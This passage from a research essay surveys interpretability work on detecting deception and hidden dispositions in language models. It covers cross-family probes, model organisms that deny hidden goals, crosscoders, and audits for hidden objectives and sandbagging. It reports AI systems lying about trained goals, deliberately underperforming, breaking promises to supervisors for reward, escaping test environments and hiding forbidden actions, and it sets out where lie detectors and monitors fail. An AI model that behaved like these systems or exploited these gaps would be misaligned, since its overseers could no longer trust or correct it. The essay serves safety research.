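To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir did the reverse. They replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output and let it answer questions. For comparison, they also replaced ten random sets of heads from the same layers:

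| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir put the heads' output from one version into another, then measured how much the model preferred a harmful answer to a harmless one. The transplanted output had 59% to 119% as much effect as the model's own output.

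The experiment is small. Each percentage in the table comes from nine questions with 16 answers each (the random column averages ten such sets). Haseeb and Tahir calculated the directions entirely from the medical version's answers. All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues had already found similar directions in that format. A version trained on insecure code would have been a harder test, and it might well have used different heads.

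Every comparison so far also uses versions of one base model, so the shared heads could be copies that fine-tuning adapted in similar ways.

### From one model family to another

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) compared small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. Syed fine-tuned each on the same insecure code and subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's, using 115 prompts. Syed measured misalignment crudely, by counting how often a model included code in its answers to questions unrelated to code.

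Within each model, subtracting the direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the models, random directions of the same size had almost no effect. In Gemma, the result depended on which random direction Syed used.

Syed moved a direction from one family to another by fitting a matrix W that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same prompts, then multiplying the direction by W. For six of the twelve pairs of models, subtracting the result reduced the number of answers with unwanted code by between 13 and 46. Random directions worked about as well, so the experiment gives no evidence that anything specific to misalignment transferred between families. A large enough change to the activations in any of many directions may be enough to stop a model from writing code.

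Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, had more success, though not with misalignment. They studied ten "behavioural axes", including refusal, toxicity, sycophancy and mathematics, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. For each axis, they computed the difference between the averages for two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests for refusal.

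They described each direction by its similarity to 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, instead of fitting a matrix. Suppose the only anchors were an arithmetic problem, a news story and an insult. A toxicity direction might have similarities of −0.1, −0.2 and 0.6 to them in one model and −0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 in another. One can compare the lists even if the first model has 4,096 numbers per activation and the second has 3,584.

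Described this way, directions for the same axis had a mean similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. The mean between Gemma and those four was only 0.19. Kim and Han then trained classifiers on four of the families and tested them on the fifth. One classifier predicted which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to, and others predicted which side of an axis a prompt was on. They scored the side-of-axis classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

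| Family left out of training | Correct axis out of ten | Mean AUROC within an axis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi (average) | 83% | 0.95 |
| Gemma | 16% | 0.74 |

A direction from other families could also change what a model did. Kim and Han averaged the refusal directions of the other four families, mapped the average into Mistral's activation space using only the anchors, and steered Mistral with it. On two sets of prompts they hadn't used to find the direction, Mistral's refusal rate was 43 and 46 percentage points higher when they added the direction than when they subtracted it. A random direction had almost no effect, so this result passes a test that Syed's did not.

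This fits the evidence that capable models agree on which inputs are alike, because the anchors record which inputs each model treats as alike. The similarity figures may be somewhat inflated, since Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that made the families most alike. They don't really explain why Gemma differed from the other families, and a smaller Gemma model also differed.

But none of the ten axes is about deception, and they are mostly about what a prompt contains. The mathematics axis separates sums from other questions, and the toxicity axis separates abusive comments from news stories. Any model that predicts text well has to represent these differences, whatever its dispositions. Refusal comes closest to a disposition, but even its direction is derived from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

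### Is there a shared signature of lying?

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026; unrelated to Microsoft's tool of the same name) also uses anchors and claims that different model families partly share a geometry of deception. Three small models, from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, answered 24 factual questions both honestly and in a fiction game whose instructions told them to give a wrong answer. Probes trained on one family's activations detected lies in another family with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.98 and a mean of 0.933. When the second family's lies came from a bluffing game instead, the mean was still 0.821.

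However, the prompts that asked for a lie were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could score well by detecting length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral text, the probes still worked between Qwen and SmolLM, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. In pairings with Phi, the probes failed or gave reversed results, and from Qwen to Phi the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding affected Phi's activations unusually strongly, so it may itself have distorted these results. Qwen and SmolLM are therefore the only pair of model families for which length is unlikely to explain the probes' success.

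Nyoma also tried steering one model with its own deception direction. Adding it to honest answers produced no coherent lies on eight facts, and subtracting it never turned a lie into the truth. This suggests that a direction can indicate a lie without causing it, though eight facts are too few to be conclusive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that lies differ a good deal even within one model. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. In a typical training pair, the model received the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the choice of layer and the choice of facts explained less than 3% each. The instructions explained almost the same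 share in a much larger Llama model.

A probe trained with the usual instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689 on ten collections of deceptive answers. The best single replacement raised this by 0.032. Choosing a different probe for each collection, with instructions aimed at a particular type of deception, raised it by 0.108. Natarajan and colleagues picked those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit on what an analyst could gain by choosing among them in advance. Still, the best instructions usually suited the type of deception in the collection. For lies that a model told under pressure, a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

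The different types of lie may still have something in common that ordinary probes miss. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading. Restricting the probe to 13 principal components, chosen using labelled examples of insider trading, raised this to 0.929. When a language model chose the components from their descriptions, without seeing any such examples, the AUROC was still 0.881. For models that deliberately underperformed, the same method only raised the score from 0.606 to 0.662. Ordinary probes apparently rely on surface features of the role-playing data, although more general information is available.

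*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a more basic problem. Kumar instructed four sizes of Gemma 3 to answer factual questions falsely and trained probes to distinguish these answers from honest ones. The AUROC was at least 0.998, but in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. In the two sizes for which Kumar separated these examples from verified lies, the probe detected both equally well. It was responding to the instruction to lie, or perhaps to an intention the instruction produced, rather than to whether the answer was a lie.

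Kumar's probes also transferred badly and inconsistently between kinds of lie. A probe trained on role-playing had an AUROC of 0.854 on lies under pressure in the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.433 in the 12-billion and 0.222 in the 27-billion. If the link between two kinds of lie changes this much within one model family, a signature from one family is unlikely to work reliably in another.

### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

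To rule out wording as an explanation, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) looks at cases where a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence. A model receives a hazardous question and has to say whether it knows the answer. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if separate tests have shown that the model does know, and honest otherwise.

Al Zami and colleagues first tried directions that contrast role-played deceptive characters with honest ones. These directions mostly tracked how answers were worded. One, based on characters who deny what they know, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, and it flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

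They then built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded private details of real places. They made the model give the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. Since the answers were identical, their wording couldn't affect the direction.

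They compared its AUROC with the scores of 1,000 random directions. Some random directions did surprisingly well, because the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions and a direction could pick up the difference in subject. The table gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
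| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction worked on Llama and Mistral, barely worked on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, although the Gemma test included only 34 lies. Al Zami and colleagues also tried it on models fine-tuned to know a user's gender but deny knowing it. In that test, it narrowly beat the random directions on Llama and failed on Mistral.

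Al Zami and colleagues built a new direction for each model, so only the method carried over. Even on the models where it worked, this isn't a signature in FLIRT's sense. The direction also indicates knowledge rather than lying. An analyst can use it to detect a false denial only because they already know what the model said, and it doesn't show why the model said it.

### The concept of lying and a motive to lie

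Every capable language model should have a concept of lying, because so much text is about people who lie. Different model families may well represent that concept in similar ways, which would explain Nyoma's results if they hold up. But that similarity would be no reason to expect the families to share a motive to lie.

Most of these experiments can't distinguish the two, because the researchers told the models to lie. A model that gives a false answer in a fiction game is doing what the user asked, and its motive may be the same as when it gives a correct answer. A probe trained on such examples can learn to recognise the concept, the instruction or the game, but not a motive to deceive, because the examples don't contain one.

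Such a probe might still catch a model that lies for its own purposes, because that model would also have to represent its statement as false. If it used the same concept to do so, the probe would respond. Experimental results so far conflict on whether the concept is active in the same way when nobody has mentioned lying.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 for detecting instructed deception, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed deception.

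Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, came to a similar conclusion using model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw they want to study. They made 13 from two Qwen models. One believes the user is a woman. Asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says it doesn't. Its written reasoning shows that it is hiding the belief, but the detectors that check its answers don't see that reasoning.

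Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities. The detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies told by the models from which the model organisms were made. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. On the model organisms, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief.

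They also examined seven earlier families of model organisms and found little evidence that these models were lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to produce the sentence, so a probe that doesn't flag the sentence as a lie may be correct.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues have since obtained much better results in the same setting (*Telling FIBS*, 2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, a false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the text alone shows that it is false. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many words at once, whereas a typical linear probe reads one layer.

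In one test, two model organisms both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. With the written reasoning removed, nobody could have told them apart from the text, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. The best result of this kind was 0.997. These results are good evidence that, within one model, something carries over from simple contradictions to lies about a trained goal, and that the earlier failures were partly due to weak probes and narrow training data.

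The result doesn't show that the lies came from the goal. Researchers trained these organisms both to have a goal and to deny it, so the denial could be a separate habit. A model trained on one particular goal may also react unusually whenever that goal comes up, whether or not it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on each model's own activations, so the result also doesn't show whether different models represent such lies in the same way.

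### Testing for a strategy nobody asked for

To test whether goal-driven deception recurs across models, researchers would need models that lie to achieve a goal, without being instructed to lie or trained on examples of lying. Reinforcement learning could give a model such a goal, and with it a reason to deceive. In Højmark and colleagues' test, a late version of o3 broke its promise to a supervisor far more often when it believed that the grader would reward finishing the task. This test is closer to what researchers need than any fiction game, because the behaviour changed with the reward the model expected.

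The same kind of comparison could show whether a probe detects the motive. Suppose a model makes the same false statement once to serve its goal, once because a user asked for it in a story, and once by mistake. A probe for the concept of lying should respond to the first two, while a probe for the motive should respond only to the first. Nyoma distinguished lies from mistakes in this way, but did not distinguish lies told for a goal from lies told on request.

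Researchers would also have to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: the conversation plainly contains the fact, the model states the fact once they remove the pressure to lie, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, and a detector that passes might still fail on other lies.

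To test for convergence, researchers would train a probe on one model's lies and convert it for a separately pretrained model using neutral prompts, as Kim and Han did with refusal. They would then compare the converted probe with random directions on answers of equal length and, where possible, identical wording. If the probe detected the concept of lying in the new model but not a goal of deceiving, a catalogue could have a reliable entry for lying without helping to identify models with that goal.

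The test would also need many honest answers. When Al Zami and colleagues set their detectors to flag 1% of honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a detector that caught 47% would flag 47 lies and 999 honest answers out of every 100,000 answers, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

Real cases of deception may soon be easier to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. A developer that kept the transcripts and weights can run the text through the model again and record the activations. The developer would still have to work out what the agent believed and was trying to achieve, but nobody would have told the agent to lie.

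## Can the unshared part be found by subtracting the shared part?

If only one model has a motive to deceive, a catalogue made from other models won't have an entry for it. An analyst might still find it by setting aside everything the catalogue names and studying the rest. This works on a binary even when the signatures miss hundreds of library functions, because a person can work through the whole list of unnamed functions.

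Elimination works only if the units are separable, so that setting one aside doesn't remove part of another, and the list of units is complete. A binary meets the first condition because each instruction normally belongs to a single function. It meets the second because everything the processor executes is somewhere in the program, so an analyst who has read every unnamed function has read whatever the attacker wrote.

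### Do features come apart?

Subtracting a shared feature can also remove part of an unshared one, because features overlap in the same activations. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. A shared feature has the direction (1, 0), and a feature unique to this model has the direction (0.8, 0.6). With strengths of 2 and 1, they produce the activation (2.8, 0.6). An analyst who knows only the shared feature can remove everything along its direction, which leaves (0, 0.6). This also removes the unique feature's larger component, 0.8, so the remainder points in a different direction from either feature. The analyst could calculate both strengths exactly from the two directions, but would need to have found the unique feature already.

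Neurons might be better units. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on *Zoom In*, now thinks they misread its evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that neurons with apparently unrelated jobs have mostly grown from one job into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and some 2–4% remain unexplained.

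If this is right, a network's neurons can serve as the list of units, and nobody has to train an autoencoder. But the percentages depend on how weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single function. In a network with a million neurons, 2–4% would still be 20,000 to 40,000 cases. A disposition could also involve many neurons, each with a harmless function of its own.

### What autoencoders leave out

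An autoencoder's list of features is incomplete, because its reconstruction never quite matches the original activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the usual measure can hide how much is missing. Language models produce a few enormous activation values, which attention heads use as a default place to direct their attention. In a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, these values put 99.89% of the variance along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share is

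U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where U₁ is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and U₂ is the unexplained share of everything else. The autoencoder reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U₁ was close to zero, but U₂ was 0.33. The total was therefore only about 0.0011 × 0.33, or 0.0004. By the usual measure, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance, although it missed a third of everything outside one direction. Across nine models, U₂ ranged from 11% to 33%.

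Delisle and Tan measured how much the missing part contributes to the output by replacing Qwen's activations at that layer with the reconstruction. The model's average loss rose from 2.510 to 2.625, so the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 11%. The increase in loss was between 0.08 and 0.24 in all nine models. Training the autoencoder with the dominant direction set aside reduced Qwen's U₂ to 22% and the increase in loss to 0.065.

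These autoencoders were fairly small, with 14,336 features for Qwen. Larger ones should miss less, but the error may never reach zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis in which the error approaches a constant above zero as the dictionary grows, for reasons that are still unclear. The survey also warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities. For instance, the share of variance an autoencoder misses can differ from the effect on the model's behaviour. In Qwen, losing a third of the variance raised the loss by less than 5%.

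### What a 95% match rate leaves open

Suppose an autoencoder finds 10,000 features in a new model, and 95% of them match entries in a catalogue. The analyst then has a manageable 500 left to inspect. But the autoencoder also fails to explain 20% of the variance, and neither the matched features nor the remaining 500 cover that part. The 95% is a share of the features the autoencoder found, and nobody knows what share of the model the matched features represent.

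Suppose one of the 500 features makes the model deceive its overseers in some rare situation. A second model that lacks this feature but is otherwise identical has 9,500 matches out of 9,999, or about 95.01%. The two models have practically the same match rate, although one of them is dangerous.

The decisive feature may not be among the 500. Delisle and Tan trained their autoencoders on 5 million tokens, so a feature active on one token in a million would have occurred about five times. An autoencoder could easily fail to learn a feature that rare, which would leave it in the unexplained remainder.

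Every feature involved in deception could also have a match. The chat models in an earlier section learned to refuse largely by using the base model's features in new situations, and a model could learn to deceive in the same way. A list of features doesn't include the connections between them, which are in the weights, whereas a ransomware analyst's list includes the code that connects the library functions. Two layers with 10,000 features each can have up to 100 million connections between them.

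An analyst who tries to save time by starting with the unmatched features that matter most to the model's predictions may end up studying artefacts of the autoencoder. When Delisle and Tan trained a second autoencoder on Qwen, about half of all features recurred, but only 6% of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage. Most of these 50 were arbitrary pieces of the dominant direction, which each autoencoder had assembled differently. With that direction set aside, about 95% of the top 50 recurred.

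### Subtracting the base model

Subtraction is much better justified when the reference is the base model that developers fine-tuned. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other exactly, and the difference contains every change that fine-tuning made. This meets the condition of completeness, but the difference may be billions of small changes with no indication of which belong together, so researchers usually compare activations instead.

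A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers both models at once. Researchers run the same text through the base and chat models and record the activations of both at the same layer. One encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, and so on. Two separate decoders then reconstruct the two activations:

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ·bⱼ and ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ·cⱼ

(leaving out a constant term in each). Every feature j thus has one direction for the base model, bⱼ, and another for the chat model, cⱼ. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, training should shrink bⱼ to zero. Researchers can therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

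score = ½ · (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))

The score is 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths in both models and 1 for a feature that seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder and colleagues found that many features with a score near 1 are not new. The original crosscoder penalises active features in proportion to the lengths of their directions. This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

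The penalty can erase a feature from a model where it is weak. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 has a true length of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For each model, training chooses the length x that minimises (true length − x)² + λx. With λ = 1, the best choice is half a unit below the true length, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature a length of 2.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, and the base model's 0.4 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

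The crosscoder can also split one feature into two, one used only for the base model and the other only for the chat model. The penalty on a shared feature is fⱼ·(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖), which equals the total penalty on the two separate features, so training does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect both problems, they calculated which multiple of each supposedly new feature best fitted the base model's activations, and which best fitted the chat model's. For a truly new feature, the first multiple should be close to zero relative to the second. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that appeared new in the original crosscoder failed this test. A version that keeps only the most active features, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Its new features included several for refusing different kinds of request,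 one for false statements by the user, and one for questions about the model's own feelings.

Even this better crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. An activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and an error, so Minder and colleagues could combine one model's reconstruction with the other's error and run the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over whole answers, the chat model's reconstruction with the base model's error closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions. The base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error closed slightly more, so the error contained at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the reconstruction did. The crosscoder did better at the start of an answer, where the chat model's reconstruction closed 78% of the gap and its error closed less than half as much.

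Fine-tuning also changes the kind of text a model processes, so a feature may appear new because an autoencoder has never seen such text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the new text from the effect of changes in the model. Researchers take an autoencoder for the base model and continue training it in stages. They first change only the text, then only the model, and finally both together. They can then check at which stage a feature changed.

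### Simpler differences

Researchers can also average the difference directly, without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They took the difference in activations at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens and averaged it over all the texts. They translated this average into words with a prompt that makes a model name whatever an inserted activation represents. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned model as it generated text. A model trained on risky financial advice produced the words "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the 10,000 texts were unrelated to that training.

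The test used 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as teaching it false facts about baking or training it to keep a word secret. An AI agent tried to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad aim.

| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
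| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These impressive results may depend on how artificial the models were. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by becoming slightly more likely to talk about baking in any context, and averaging picks up this constant tendency. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, no agent scored above 2 on average. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

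*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' outputs instead. At each of about 30,000 positions in ordinary text, it subtracts the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then lists the tokens recorded most often. A token's score can rise a lot while the token remains far too improbable for the model ever to write, so the list can include things that ordinary questioning would miss. This method beat average activation differences at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

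More elaborate methods don't necessarily do better. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where standard crosscoders struggle. On ten test models, it did better than other autoencoder-based methods but only about as well as the simpler methods.

### Audits for a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether people can find a hidden objective is the audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers taught a language model 52 invented facts about the preferences of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The model learned to act on these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide this.

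Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The successful teams used autoencoders, attempts to trick the model and searches of the training data, so their success isn't evidence that subtraction alone would have been enough.

Kocher and colleagues later tried their method on a public copy of this experiment, made with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Their list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 preferences, including "Kotlin", a programming language, in fifth place and "chocolate" in eighth. Names of colours appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, because the preference for them applied only to answers in Spanish.

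Recognising "chocolate" as a clue is much easier for someone who has the list of preferences. An auditor without the list would see chocolate, Kotlin and a lot of chemical elements, and would have to guess what they had in common. The top tokens were variants of "AI", which would help, since all 52 preferences are about AI reward models.

A later audit, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), went worse. The hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. According to Kocher and colleagues, two of five models underperformed on certain tests and three were normal, and the auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. They classified only one of the five correctly, while calling all five normal would have been right about three. Sandbagging may also be hard to find from a list of tokens, because it has no subject matter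 of its own.

### Changes that came too early or all at once

Subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned model removes whatever they have in common, including anything harmful. A disposition that arose in pretraining is in both models, so the difference doesn't contain it. Fine-tuning might make an inherited disposition more active, as it did with the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, and that change in activity could show up in the difference. But Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

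Pretraining has no useful earlier model to subtract, because the network starts from random weights and everything it has learned is new. An analyst who compared it with a model from another pretraining run would again be matching convergent parts.

After long reinforcement learning, the earlier model is available to subtract, but training may have changed the model's skills, reasoning style and attitude to graders all at once. The difference between the two versions would then contain all of these changes. The successes described above mostly involve models with one narrow change, and the results weakened when researchers diluted the training data.

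A developer could instead subtract each version from the next one in the same run, for example with the four versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested. Neighbouring versions differ less, so there is less to sort through. But a disposition that grew slowly over 100 versions might change by only a hundredth of its final strength at each step, which could be too little to notice.

Some leading interpretability teams no longer aim mainly to explain a whole network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models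 can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this behaviour needs to be explained.

An investigation that starts from something the model did doesn't need a complete list of features. It examines what the model was representing at that moment, whether or not other models share those features. Because it starts from behavior, it can't uncover a disposition that hasn't yet affected what the model does.
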